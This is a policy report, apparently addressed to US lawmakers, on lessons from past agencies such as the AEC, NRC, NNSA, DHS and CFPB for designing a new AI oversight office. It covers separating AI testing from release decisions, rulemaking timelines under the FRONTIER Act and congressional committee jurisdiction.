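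Self-regulation was only partly to blame. Much of the pollution dates from the 1940s to the 1960s, when environmental law was weak and the government was racing to build bombs. But self-regulation and secrecy made the damage harder to discover and correct. In 1984 a federal court ruled that the Y-12 plant had to obey the hazardous waste law, which the department had resisted. In 1988 Congress added an outside reviewer, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. It can investigate and publish recommendations, which the secretary must publicly accept or reject, but it cannot give orders.

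#### A semi-autonomous agency

The next crisis came in 1999, when a House committee reported that China had stolen design information about American nuclear warheads. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, fired the scientist Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling secrets, but he pleaded guilty to only one, and they never proved he was a spy. The security problems were still real. A presidential advisory panel under former senator Warren Rudman judged the department incapable of reforming itself and recommended a semi-autonomous or fully independent weapons agency.

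Congress chose to make the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) a semi-autonomous agency within the Department of Energy. It opened in March 2000. The energy secretary could direct NNSA staff through the agency's administrator, but other department officials could not. President Bill Clinton initially told Energy Secretary Bill Richardson to perform the administrator's duties himself and to let department officials also hold the matching posts at the NNSA. Congress objected and later banned officials from holding posts in both.

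On paper, the NNSA's staff had much the same protection as FERC's, but the protection worked less well. FERC mostly decides individual cases, and the law makes its decisions final. The NNSA runs laboratories and factories day to day, and the department kept its own offices for matters such as safety, security and budgets, so an NNSA manager could get instructions from one set of officials and objections from another.

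In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences at Y-12 and reached the building that stored weapons-grade uranium. Congress then appointed a panel led by Norman Augustine, a former defense executive, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral. Augustine said in 2014 that "the 'NNSA experiment' involving creation of a semiautonomous organization has failed", according to Nextgov's *U.S. Nuclear Security Agency Has 'Failed,' Advisory Panel Says* (2014).

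The panel's final report criticized the overlapping headquarters staffs of the department and the NNSA. Officials in both could hold up work, and it was often unclear who was responsible for finishing it. The panel proposed replacing the NNSA with an office fully inside the department, under a secretary who understood nuclear weapons, rather than making the NNSA more independent. Augustine called complete independence a "very inferior second-best option" (Exchange Monitor, *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 20 No. 9*).

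The panel attributed the problems only partly to structure. Mies (2016) told Congress that the root problem was the loss of focus on nuclear weapons after the Cold War. If so, an agency might have struggled wherever in government it was housed.

Later evidence favors that interpretation. Congress did not adopt the panel's main proposal, the merger that Augustine had considered the best option, and the NNSA remains semi-autonomous in 2026. Yet the National Academies' follow-up report, *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020), found that the situation had improved. By then the government had renewed its emphasis on nuclear weapons, and the NNSA had taken steps to improve its management.

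### Did separation make nuclear power safer or just harder to build?

One reason to separate regulation from promotion is to build trust in the regulator. An NRC historian argued in a 2014 article that splitting the two "led the way in ensuring credible oversight" (NRC, 2014). Companies and neighbors of a plant have more reason to believe a safety finding if the agency gains nothing by approving the plant.

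The safety record since 1979 is good. No member of the public is known to have died from radiation from an American commercial reactor. Unplanned automatic shutdowns at the typical plant fell from about seven in 1980 to about one in 1990. The NRC's stricter rules after Three Mile Island probably helped, but the industry also founded its own inspection institute in 1979 and had strong financial reasons to keep its plants running. The record does not show how much of the improvement came from separating regulation from promotion.

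Separation also did not stop the regulator from considering a company's costs. In 2001 the NRC let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio run for several weeks past the date by which NRC staff had wanted it inspected. When the plant shut down, workers found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency's wish to limit the owner's losses had strongly influenced its decision to allow the delay.

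The case against separation is that it produced a regulator with no stake in new reactors. Its officials get blamed for an accident but get little credit for a safe plant that replaces a dirty coal plant, so they have reason to ask for another study. According to the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, many observers regard the AEC's end as a major turning point for the industry.

Between 1978 and 2012, the NRC did not approve construction of any new power reactors. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing its first design for approval, and costs like these can stop a small company before it builds anything.

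The timing does not fit the claim that separation caused the collapse in reactor orders. Construction costs were already rising fast for plants begun in the late 1960s under the AEC, before the separation. Utilities canceled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, mainly because electricity demand grew more slowly than expected and borrowing was expensive. The Senate committee had planned for 1,000 reactors by 2000, but the country ended up with about 100. Between 1979 and 2007, the NRC received no applications for new power reactors to approve.

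Recent projects also show that licensing is only one obstacle. The two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion. They already had a license, and much of the overrun came from unfinished designs, poor construction work and the bankruptcy of Westinghouse, the reactor supplier. NuScale won approval for its first design in January 2023, but its first customers canceled their project that November as the expected price of power rose.

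#### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

Congress tried to make the NRC take the benefits of nuclear power into account without making it responsible for promoting reactors. In the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, Congress told the NRC to regulate efficiently and not limit nuclear power unnecessarily, and reduced the fees that developers of advanced reactors pay for reviews.

President Trump went further in Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, which set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors and ordered a rewrite of the NRC's rules. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as directing the agency "to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power development". That comes close to giving the NRC the AEC's old duty to promote nuclear power. In June 2025 Trump also fired NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson.

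The NRC has since proposed or adopted several large changes. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reports on a 553-page licensing proposal. In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule that would limit the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel that objected in 1956, to safety-significant issues such as "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). This could save experts from reviewing routine designs, but someone else would have to identify which designs are not routine.

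Another NRC rule reconnects regulation with promotion. It will let companies support a commercial license application with an earlier Energy or Defense Department authorization of a demonstration reactor. The applicant must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Reusing test data is sensible, as long as NRC staff still reach their own conclusions.

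Faster licensing does not necessarily require less independence. The NRC took about 18 months to review the safety of a reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming, finishing in December 2025, well ahead of the original schedule. Learning whether faster reviews miss more problems will take years of reactor operation.

### When an AI agency can both help and judge

An agency can safely regulate and promote the same technology if it loses nothing by giving a developer bad news. A laboratory meets this condition if it charges the same for a test whether the model passes or fails. The Atomic Energy Commission did not, because rejecting a breeder reactor would have set back its own program.

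| Help for AI developers | What a bad result would cost the agency | Should it also decide on release? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing test methods and explaining them | Almost nothing | It can |
| Testing a model for dangerous weapons knowledge | Little, unless it fears losing access to future models | It can, if the developer must provide access |
| Lending computers for a joint research project | A partner and perhaps the project | No, unless a separate body inside it has the final decision |
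| Promising to get a certain number of AI projects running by a set date | A missed public target | No |

The Energy Department is well suited to testing AI models. It has 17 national laboratories and some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and many of its scientists are cleared to work with nuclear weapons secrets. A civilian office would struggle to judge whether a model's answer about bomb design was dangerously accurate, because it could not hire many people who knew the right answer. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration has already worked with Anthropic on a tool for detecting dangerous nuclear questions.

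The department is also one of the government's main promoters of AI. It leads the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI, and has signed agreements with companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It has offered federal land for data centers, and Secretary Wright pressed FERC to speed up their connection to the grid. If the department's testers found a serious danger in a partner's model, blocking it could disrupt the secretary's own projects.

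The best use of the department is to have its laboratories test AI models while another agency decides whether companies may release them. Some bills would place AI evaluation in the department. That could work for testing, but any power to block a release should go to a body with final authority, as the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has over its cases. Autonomy like that of the National Nuclear Security Administration would be riskier, because department officials could still interfere through budgets, security rules and staffing.

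The deciding agency would also need some of its own experts, for the reason the Senate committee gave in 1974. A small team could choose some of the tests, examine the raw results and ask a second laboratory to check a surprising finding, without having to repeat every classified test. No laboratory should test a model it helped to build.

This separation would make two agencies compete for the few people who understand both frontier AI and nuclear weapons, much as congressional staff feared in the 1950s. Developers may also be less open with laboratories that pass bad results to a regulator. While testing is voluntary and nobody can block a release, combining help and testing in one office may be worth the risk, especially if its technical staff can publish their findings or, for classified work, send them directly to Congress. Once the government can stop a release, it should separate the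 two before the first difficult case.

The deciding agency should also have to consider the benefits of AI, including those lost when a decision is delayed. Congress could set a deadline for each decision and require written reasons for a refusal. It should not set a target for the number of models approved, because every refusal would then count against the agency.

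## How long a new agency takes to work

Whatever powers Congress gives an AI agency, the agency will not be able to do its work for some time after the law takes effect. Four dates help to measure this delay: the day the president signs the law (enactment), the day the agency formally opens, the day it first uses one of its main powers, and the day it begins to perform reliably (operational capacity). The last date is the hardest to identify.

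### Four dates for four agencies

Besides the three earlier cases, the table includes the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis to protect borrowers and other customers of financial companies. It is the most useful comparison for AI because it is fairly small and it writes and enforces rules for companies.

| Agency | Enactment | Formal opening | First use of a main power | Reliable performance | Measure of reliable performance |
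|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Homeland Security | November 2002 | January 2003 | March 2003, border inspections (inherited) | Fiscal 2013 | First clean audit of all its financial statements |
| Department of Energy | August 1977 | October 1977 | October 1977, oil price and allocation controls (inherited) | January 1991 | First successful release of emergency oil in a supply crisis |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | December 2004 | April 2005 | Early 2006, first yearly budget prepared under the director | 2010 at the earliest | Teams in place to follow up vague terrorism warnings |
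| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | July 2010 | July 2011 | July 2011, examinations of large banks (inherited) | January 2013 | Major mortgage rules issued by the legal deadline |

Each agency in the table has a different measure, so the last two columns cannot show that the CFPB was five times as good at starting up as Energy. A clean audit is evidence of good bookkeeping but only weak evidence of good border security. The Energy Department sold about 17 million barrels of emergency oil during the Gulf War, but it might have been able to do so years earlier if a similar crisis had occurred.

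Homeland Security, Energy and the CFPB could each use a main power as soon as they received it, because experienced staff came with it. The Director of National Intelligence had a largely new job and took longer. An AI regulator with new powers and no inherited staff would start in a worse position than any of them.

### GAO's estimate of five to seven years

GAO has often told Congress that a large merger takes at least five to seven years. In September 2002, while Congress was still debating Homeland Security, GAO held a forum and invited 21 people who had managed or studied big organizational changes, including managers from Citigroup, Hewlett-Packard and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). GAO's summary of the forum (2002) gives the figure in parentheses and credits it to GAO's earlier work, but doesn't name that work or list any cases.

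GAO stated the estimate more firmly each time it repeated it. *Results-Oriented Cultures* (2003) introduced it with "experience shows". For that report, GAO interviewed experts and read studies, mostly of private mergers, to compile a list of good management practices. It did not measure how long mergers took. In 2008 testimony about Homeland Security, GAO said its prior work had "found" the figure.

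The estimate is therefore a rule of thumb from experienced people. It covers the time until a change is complete and employees have adopted a lasting new culture, and an agency can start doing useful work well before then. It may also be too low for some agencies. The IRS expected its modernization to take 10 years and was halfway through in 2003.

The forum's participants also warned that productivity usually falls just after private companies merge, because managers concentrate on combining the organizations and employees worry about their jobs. If Congress moved the Commerce Department's testing center into a new agency, the center might test fewer models in its first year there than it did before.

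### Homeland Security's management record

In January 2003, before most of the 22 agencies had moved, GAO put the new department on its High-Risk List of federal operations especially vulnerable to waste or mismanagement. GAO was worried about the size of the merger and the agencies' existing problems. More than four years later, the department still had no comprehensive strategy for combining its parts, no timeline and no dedicated team, according to GAO auditors quoted by UPI (2007).

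Homeland Security did not get a clean audit until fiscal 2013. A clean audit means that the auditors found the financial statements fairly presented. Fiscal 2025 was the department's thirteenth clean audit in a row, according to its *Fiscal Year 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2026).

The systems that produce those statements are still weak. In GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, *Department of Homeland Security*, Currie (2025) said that from 2013 to 2024 the department never got a clean opinion on its internal controls, the checks meant to prevent errors and unauthorized changes. The department hopes to complete two straight years without a serious weakness by November 2029, 27 years after the law that created it. FEMA alone uses six separate systems for finance and purchasing.

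Other parts of Homeland Security's record are better. In 2023, GAO narrowed its high-risk concern to the department's computer systems and financial management, after what FedScoop describes as "substantial progress" in other areas. Currie reports that the department had carried out 84% of the recommendations GAO made four years earlier, compared with 70% across the government. In 2025, GAO added federal disaster assistance to the High-Risk List, but Homeland Security is only partly responsible because more than 30 federal bodies share that work.

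Progress has been slow since then. In July 2026, DHS had 39 open top-priority recommendations from GAO and had carried out five since May 2025 (HSToday's *GAO: DHS Faces 39 Priority Recommendations*). In October 2025, it also dissolved an important office that oversaw major purchases (HSToday's *GAO: DHS Acquisition Costs Rise by $11.4B*).

#### Staff morale

Morale at the Department of Homeland Security has been low for most of its history. Bloomberg Government's *Homeland Security Notches Worker Morale Boosts in Annual Ranking* (2024) called it the most improved large agency that year, though it was still near the bottom of the ranking. In the Partnership for Public Service's *2024 Best Places to Work in the Federal Government Rankings* (2025), the department came 14th of 18 large agencies, scoring 65.1 out of 100.

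Its score in the next survey was 26.1, but that does not mean morale fell by more than half. According to its *Data Dashboard*, the Partnership ran this survey because the government had canceled its own 2025 employee survey. The Partnership warns that the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. Only a little over 1,100 of Homeland Security's more than 260,000 employees answered. The score for the whole government was also low, at 32.0.

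The merger did not cause all of these problems, since some of the agencies were badly managed before they joined. Officers also kept inspecting passports despite the weak accounting. Still, building common systems for so many agencies has taken more than 20 years. An AI office within the Commerce Department could avoid much of that work by using Commerce's payroll, accounting and computer systems from its first day. An independent commission would have to build its own systems or pay another agency to provide them.

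### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Before the 2008 crisis, seven federal agencies shared responsibility for protecting financial consumers. Bank regulators treated this work as less important than keeping banks solvent, and many mortgage brokers and payday lenders had no federal examiner at all. The Dodd-Frank Act, which President Obama signed on July 21, 2010, moved most of the work to the CFPB. The bureau took over functions from the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the FTC, the housing department and three regulators of banks and credit unions.

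#### A year to prepare

Dodd-Frank deliberately left time between its enactment and the new bureau's opening. The treasury secretary had 60 days to choose the date when existing regulators' powers would transfer to the bureau. That date had to be at least 180 days after enactment and normally no more than a year after. Secretary Timothy Geithner chose July 21, 2011. The existing regulators kept their powers until then, so bank customers did not lose protection while the bureau hired staff.

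In September 2010 Obama asked Elizabeth Warren, a Harvard law professor who had proposed such an agency, to set it up within the Treasury. The Federal Reserve funded the bureau, so Warren's team did not have to wait for a yearly budget from Congress. The law also let the bureau pay more than most federal agencies. The bureau had about 500 employees when it opened, including some from the old regulators.

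#### A bureau without a director

The bureau opened without a confirmed director. In May 2011, 44 Republican senators had said they would block any nominee until Congress restructured the bureau, including by replacing its single director with a board. Obama nominated Richard Cordray, a former Ohio attorney general, in July, and Republicans blocked him in December.

While the bureau had no director, it could use the powers it had inherited, such as examining large banks. But the inspectors general of the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had concluded that it could not use its new authority over payday lenders and other nonbank companies until it had a director. On January 4, 2012, Obama appointed Cordray without a Senate vote, saying that the Senate was in recess. The bureau started its program for supervising nonbank companies the next day.

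The lack of a director therefore delayed the new powers by more than five months. Cordray's appointment then left the bureau's decisions open to legal challenge until the Senate confirmed him in July 2013. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that Obama had acted unlawfully by appointing members of another agency on the same day and in the same way, but by then Cordray had formally ratified his earlier decisions.

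Even so, the bureau issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013, by the Dodd-Frank deadline. Other regulators missed many of their deadlines under the same law. The year of preparation and the bureau's secure funding probably both helped, but the evidence does not show how much each contributed.

#### The cutbacks of 2025 and 2026

An agency can also lose its ability to operate. In February 2025 President Trump fired Rohit Chopra, the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, became acting director and told employees to stop most of their work. In July Congress cut the bureau's maximum funding by almost half, from 12% to 6.5% of a figure based on the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses.

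The administration also tried to fire as much as 90% of the staff. A federal judge temporarily barred the firings in March 2025, and the administration proposed a smaller cut a year later. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash* (2026) reports that in June the appeals court refused to let the administration immediately cut the workforce by about two-thirds. Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* reports that the plan would cut around half of the remaining workforce. Both figures may be right if Reuters counted from an earlier, larger staff.

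In July the bureau and its union agreed to pause the layoffs until the Senate confirmed a permanent director, and a judge approved the agreement (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026). Trump's nominee was Brian Johnson, a Capital One executive who had been the bureau's deputy director in Trump's first term. On September 17 the Senate Banking Committee voted 13 to 11 to send his nomination to the full Senate (Reuters, *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog*, 2026).

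The court orders kept people in their jobs but could not make the bureau's leaders open new investigations. The budget that had helped the bureau start quickly protected it less than its designers had hoped, because a later Congress could lower the budget's limit.

### Could an AI office write its rules in 180 days?

The FRONTIER Act would allow much less time than Dodd-Frank did. Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would have 180 days from enactment to issue three sets of rules:

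- minimum requirements for the safety plans that large frontier developers must publish
- requirements for licensing and overseeing independent verification organizations, the private auditors
- criteria for deciding when a change to a model or a safety plan is big enough to trigger further duties

Dodd-Frank allowed the CFPB to open no earlier than 180 days after enactment. It opened a year after enactment and had another 18 months to write its mortgage rules, or 30 months in total. Those rules were unusually long and complicated, but the bureau also had far more people to write them.

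The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary without a Senate vote, which would save time. However, none of the nine sections in Rep. Lori Trahan's summary provides an appropriation or special hiring authority, both of which the June draft included. The rules must also go through the ordinary federal procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposal and considers public comments before issuing a final rule.

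#### The critical path

A critical path is the chain of steps that determines how long a project takes, because each step must wait for the one before it. The estimate below assumes that one team works on all three sets of rules at once.

| Step | Days | Running total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and appoint the under secretary | 30 | 30 | Assumption |
| Hire the people who will write the rules | 100 | 130 | Roughly the recent federal average |
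| Draft the proposed rules | 60 | 190 | Assumption |
| White House review of the proposals | 60 | 250 | Assumption, below the usual 90-day limit |
| Public comment | 60 | 310 | Usual minimum for important rules |
| Read the comments and revise | 60 | 370 | Assumption |
| White House review of the final rules | 60 | 430 | Assumption, below the usual 90-day limit |

The White House review limit and the comment period come from executive orders, and the other periods could easily be longer. Even if they weren't, the office would still be drafting its proposals at the deadline. The rules would take 430 days, or about 14 months, and would be 250 days late.

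That delay would cause trouble for developers too. They would have to publish their safety plans a year after enactment, 65 days before the release of the final rules on what the plans must contain. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed auditor, but no auditor could get a license until the licensing rules were ready.

A determined Commerce Department might still meet the deadline. Suppose it appointed the under secretary in 10 days, borrowed a team in 15 and drafted the rules in 45. If the White House took 20 days for each of its two reviews, and the department allowed 30 days for comments and 30 for revisions, the total would be 170 days. But this schedule leaves no time for hiring and gives outside experts half the usual time to find mistakes.

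An agency that misses such a deadline can normally still issue the rule, although someone can ask a court to order it to act. The main consequence is therefore a longer period without rules.

#### What would change the total

| Arrangement | Days until the first binding rules | Compared with 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| The bill as introduced | 430 | 250 late |
| The head needs Senate confirmation, and hiring waits | 580 | 400 late |
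| Staff at an existing center write the rules | 315 | 135 late |
| A new office may issue interim rules | 250 | 70 late |
| An existing center writes interim rules | 135 | 45 early |

The Senate estimate allows 60 days to choose a nominee and 120 for confirmation. Johnson's nomination to lead the CFPB took 56 days just to get from the July 23 hearing (Heltman 2026, *CFPB director nomination hearing*) to the committee vote. An under secretary might be confirmed faster, because the Senate began confirming some lower-ranking nominees in large groups in 2025.

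Confirmation lets senators question the nominee and get commitments in public. Congress could still avoid most of the delay by naming an existing official to hire staff and sign rules until the Senate votes. The bill should say this explicitly, because the general law on acting officials covers posts that someone has left, not new posts that have never been filled.

Using an existing center saves the most time on hiring. The estimate allows 15 days to assemble a team from the Commerce Department's testing center and assumes that the secretary appoints the under secretary while the team is drafting. But the center's staff are mainly testers and would need lawyers from elsewhere in the department. Writing rules would also leave them less time to test models.

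An interim rule takes effect before the agency considers public comments, so the first binding rule doesn't have to wait for the comment period, the revision or the second White House review. Agencies can already skip advance comment when they have good cause, but courts often find that a short deadline isn't a sufficient reason, so Congress would do better to authorize interim rules in the bill.

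In March 2020, Congress let the Small Business Administration issue rules without first taking public comment for a program of emergency loans to small businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic. The agency issued its first rule six days after the law was enacted but then had to amend its rules repeatedly. Interim rules would suit the basic contents of a safety plan, because the under secretary could correct them later. They would be riskier for licensing auditors, because a weak firm could get a license and begin work before anyone had commented on the standard. Congress could also make any interim rule expire after a year, so that the office would have to finish a permanent one.

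Money could also speed up hiring, with some loss of quality. Congress created the Transportation Security Administration in November 2001 and gave it a year to put federal screeners in commercial airports. The agency hired more than 50,000 people and met the deadline, but it let many start before finishing their background checks and later dismissed more than 1,000. An AI office that handles company secrets and dangerous test results could not safely let staff start before their checks were finished.

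The simplest change to the FRONTIER Act would be to start the 180 days once the under secretary is in office and has a budget, and to set a separate deadline for the appointment. Developers' deadlines should then run from the date of the final rules.

### Early signs of trouble

Within the first year, Congress should be able to see some signs that a new AI office is failing, without waiting years for an audit, although each sign can have an innocent explanation.

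| Sign | Probably harmless | More serious |
|---|---|---|
| Acting leaders | A permanent head is on the way, and the acting one can sign rules | A year has passed, or important decisions are waiting for a permanent head |
| Missed deadlines | The office explains the delay, sets a new date and meets it | It misses the new date or stops giving one |
| Borrowed staff | They fill gaps while the office hires its own people | Most technical staff still belong to other agencies after a year |
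| Unpublished work | Officials withhold dangerous details but release a summary | Regular public reports stop, with no date for resuming them |

Borrowed staff are the hardest sign to interpret. Borrowing is often the quickest way to get expertise. The CFPB benefited from people who had worked for the old regulators, but they had moved to the bureau permanently. The intelligence director's office relied heavily on officers on loan, so its acting head could shrink it in 2026 by sending them back. An AI office should be able to say how many testers it would have left if every other agency recalled the staff it had lent.

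An office that publishes nothing may have stopped working or may be withholding its results. In June 2026, the administration told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews, which made it harder for outsiders to tell whether the center was still testing. If some results must stay secret, the office could still publish how many models it tested, how many tests it finished before release and how many permanent technical employees it had. Congress would need all three figures, because an office can finish every test on time by choosing to test very few models.

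## Settling which congressional committees oversee the agency

Several congressional committees may claim authority over a new AI office, and the law that creates the office may not settle which one is in charge. When Congress merged 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security, most of the committees that had overseen those agencies kept their authority. Ten years later, more than 90 committees and subcommittees claimed authority over some part of the department.

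### How committees control an agency

Authorizing committees write the laws that create an agency, define its powers and permit Congress to fund it. The appropriations committees, one in each chamber, propose how much money it gets each year. They can also bar the agency from spending money on a particular activity, which stops the work without changing the agency's legal powers. Both kinds of committee can hold hearings and demand documents. In the Senate, an authorizing committee usually questions the president's nominee to lead the agency.

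Merging agencies does not merge the congressional committees that oversee them. Agencies are merged by a law that both chambers pass and the president signs, but each chamber decides its own committees' jurisdiction, mostly by subject. A committee that handled customs revenue before a merger therefore still handles it afterward. Where the rules are unclear, the chamber's parliamentarian decides which committee gets a bill, and that choice becomes a precedent for later bills, according to Good Authority's *There's just one Department of Homeland Security* (2021).

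Members of Congress rarely give up jurisdiction willingly, because a seat on a committee that handles a prominent issue brings them publicity and donations. They may even change an agency merger to protect their jurisdiction. *Turf Wars* (O'Hara, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) describes how the House Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax and trade law, kept its jurisdiction in 2002 by insisting that the Treasury retain control of customs revenue.

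### Homeland Security's many overseers

In 2004 the 9/11 Commission urged Congress to create "a single, principal point of oversight and review for homeland security". It wanted one permanent committee in each chamber.

In 2002, the House used a temporary select committee to combine other committees' recommendations into one Homeland Security bill. It made a homeland security committee permanent in January 2005, but with large exceptions to its jurisdiction. The Transportation Committee kept primary jurisdiction over the Coast Guard, and the new committee could not handle immigration policy or customs revenue. Its jurisdiction did include "overall homeland security policy", but the Rules Committee chairman assured members that this phrase would not take bills from other committees. By 2015, the committee had received only one bill on that basis, according to O'Hara and colleagues. The House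 has since added cybersecurity to the committee's jurisdiction (U.S. House of Representatives, *House Committee on Homeland Security*).

In October 2004 the Senate made its Governmental Affairs Committee the lead overseer of the Department of Homeland Security and added "Homeland Security" to the committee's name. It left the Coast Guard, airport security, the Secret Service and most immigration work with other committees. The House and Senate lead committees therefore covered different parts of the department, which made it harder for them to negotiate a single bill.

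#### What the counts measure

| Period | Reported number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 51 | 13 committees and 38 subcommittees, in the House alone |
| 2004 | 88 | Committees and subcommittees |
| 2011–2012 | 92 | Committees and subcommittees |
| 2011–2012 | 119 | The same 92, plus 27 caucuses, commissions and other groups |
| 2014 | 108 | Committees and subcommittees, according to the homeland security secretary |
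| 2021 | More than 90 | Committees and subcommittees |

The figures for 2004 and 2011–2012 come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2014), which campaigned for fewer overseers. O'Hara and colleagues describe all 119 bodies as committees and subcommittees, but the department's chart also includes caucuses, informal groups with no power over an agency. The secretary's figure of 108 may have been out of date, because the same number appears in the title of an appendix to the National Research Council's *Export Control Challenges Associated with Securing the Homeland* (2012).

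These totals count a committee that contacted the department once the same as one that contacted it hundreds of times. The department's chart for 2011–2012 also breaks down 2,996 hearings, briefings and meetings by committee in each chamber.

| Committees, with their subcommittees | Share of House contacts | Share of Senate contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | 47.2% | 45.4% |
| Appropriations | 21.9% | 28.9% |
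| All others | 30.9% | 25.7% |

If every other committee had stopped contacting the department, and these two had not increased their own requests, its contacts would have fallen by about 29%. That is a useful reduction, but much smaller than one might expect from a count of more than 100 overseers.

Comparisons with other departments can also mislead. The Sunnylands-Aspen Institute Task Force's *Task Force Report on Streamlining and Consolidating Congressional Oversight* (2013) lists only the Armed Services and Intelligence committees as the Defense Department's main overseers. But the department had 36 overseers when counted the way critics count Homeland Security's.

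#### The cost in time

The Department of Homeland Security counted 370 hearings and more than 5,000 briefings in 2007 and 2008. In 2011 and 2012, its officials took part in 289 hearings and more than 4,300 briefings and other meetings, according to the Sunnylands-Aspen Institute Task Force. The workload apparently fell even though the number of overseers did not, so the number of overseers is a poor measure of the burden.

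The Department of Homeland Security estimated that answering Congress in 2009 took the equivalent of 66 full-time employees, or $10 million. That is very little for an organization of more than 200,000, but hearings take up the time of a few senior officials whom the department can't easily replace for the day. The same number of hearings would be a much greater burden on an AI office with 100 employees.

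### Energy and intelligence

In February 1977, a few months before Congress created the Department of Energy, the Senate moved most energy policy from several committees to a new Energy and Natural Resources Committee. Nuclear safety went to the Environment and Public Works Committee, so the Senate's committees, like the agencies, separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation. The Finance Committee kept energy taxes, and the Armed Services Committee kept nuclear weapons.

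The House rejected a plan for a single energy committee in 1974. When President Carter sent Congress a large energy package in 1977, House Speaker Tip O'Neill divided it among five standing committees, gave them deadlines and had a temporary committee combine the results. The House passed the package in August. The Senate had a new energy committee, but it still split the package into separate bills and got stuck on natural gas prices, and Congress did not finish until October 1978. Deadlines and a temporary committee helped the House work around its divided jurisdiction, but having a single energy committee could not resolve the Senate's disagreement about policy.

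In 1980 the House again refused to create a separate energy committee. It made its commerce committee the lead on energy and renamed it Energy and Commerce, but other committees kept jurisdiction over subjects such as energy research.

For intelligence, the 9/11 Commission recommended either a joint committee of both chambers or one committee in each chamber that could both authorize and appropriate money. Congress did neither. The Senate ended term limits for members of its Intelligence Committee, which let them build expertise, but voted against giving the committee power over appropriations. In 2007 the House set up a panel within its Appropriations Committee that included some Intelligence Committee members. The panel could only advise on spending, and the House abolished it in 2011.

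Defense appropriators still control most intelligence money. An agency that dislikes the Intelligence Committee's instructions can try to get a better result from the appropriators.

### Do more committees mean better oversight?

O'Hara and colleagues argue that an agency overseen by many committees answers to none of them, because it can choose which instructions to follow. Most of them worked for the House Homeland Security Committee, which would have gained from consolidating oversight, but they give some good examples. In 2011 the House referred a bill on biological and other unconventional weapons to six committees. Only the Homeland Security Committee voted on it, and the bill died at the end of 2012. In 2013 and 2014 four House committees produced separate cybersecurity bills, and only some of them became law. Meanwhile, President Obama set up a voluntary cybersecurity program by executive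 order.

Joshua Clinton and colleagues found that Congress has less influence over an agency, relative to the president, when more committees monitor it. Their study relied on federal executives' impressions of who influenced them.

When several committees can oversee an agency, each may assume that another will act, so overlap does not guarantee oversight. In 2020, Homeland Security's intelligence office circulated reports about journalists to law enforcement officers in Portland, Oregon. Good Authority notes that Congress provided little oversight of this, even though several committees could claim jurisdiction over the department.

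In 2004, Henry Waxman, then the senior Democrat on the House Government Reform Committee, argued against relying on a single committee, warning that it "tends to get to be quite comfortable with the bureaucracy". He had his own committee's jurisdiction to protect, and he was talking about officials rather than companies. But his argument also applies to industry, because a company can focus its donations and lobbying more easily on one committee than on several.

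The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is the best historical test of concentrating oversight in one committee. Congress created it in 1946 with members from both chambers, gave it nearly exclusive control of nuclear legislation and, unusually for a joint committee, let it send bills to the floor. The committee developed expertise, but it also promoted nuclear power and sometimes pressed the Atomic Energy Commission to build reactors faster. It could still correct the agency, as it did after the dispute over the breeder reactor near Detroit, when it backed the 1957 law that made safety reports public. Congress abolished the committee in 1977, after critics came to see it as too close to the industry.

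People disagree about how many committees should oversee the agency partly because some have legislation in mind and others have investigations in mind. A bill may need approval from every committee that receives it, but one committee is enough to start an investigation. If six committees decide independently and each has an 80% chance of approving a bill, all six will approve it only 26% of the time. If each has a 30% chance of investigating a hidden accident, at least one will investigate 88% of the time. Industry may therefore prefer many committees when it wants to stop a bill and a single friendly committee when it wants to avoid an investigation.

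That favors giving one committee in each chamber the lead on AI legislation and leaving other committees free to investigate. The House can set deadlines for any other committee that receives an AI bill, so that the committee cannot block the bill by failing to act. To reduce repeated questions, the committees could share members, as the Sunnylands-Aspen Institute Task Force recommended for Homeland Security.

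### The 2026 dispute over an AI committee

AI already falls under many committees. In the House, the Science Committee oversees NIST, and Energy and Commerce oversees the FTC. The Judiciary Committee has a subcommittee with artificial intelligence in its name, according to Future of Life Institute's *The Staffer's Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026). Any of the three could reasonably oversee a Commerce Department office that wrote rules for AI developers.

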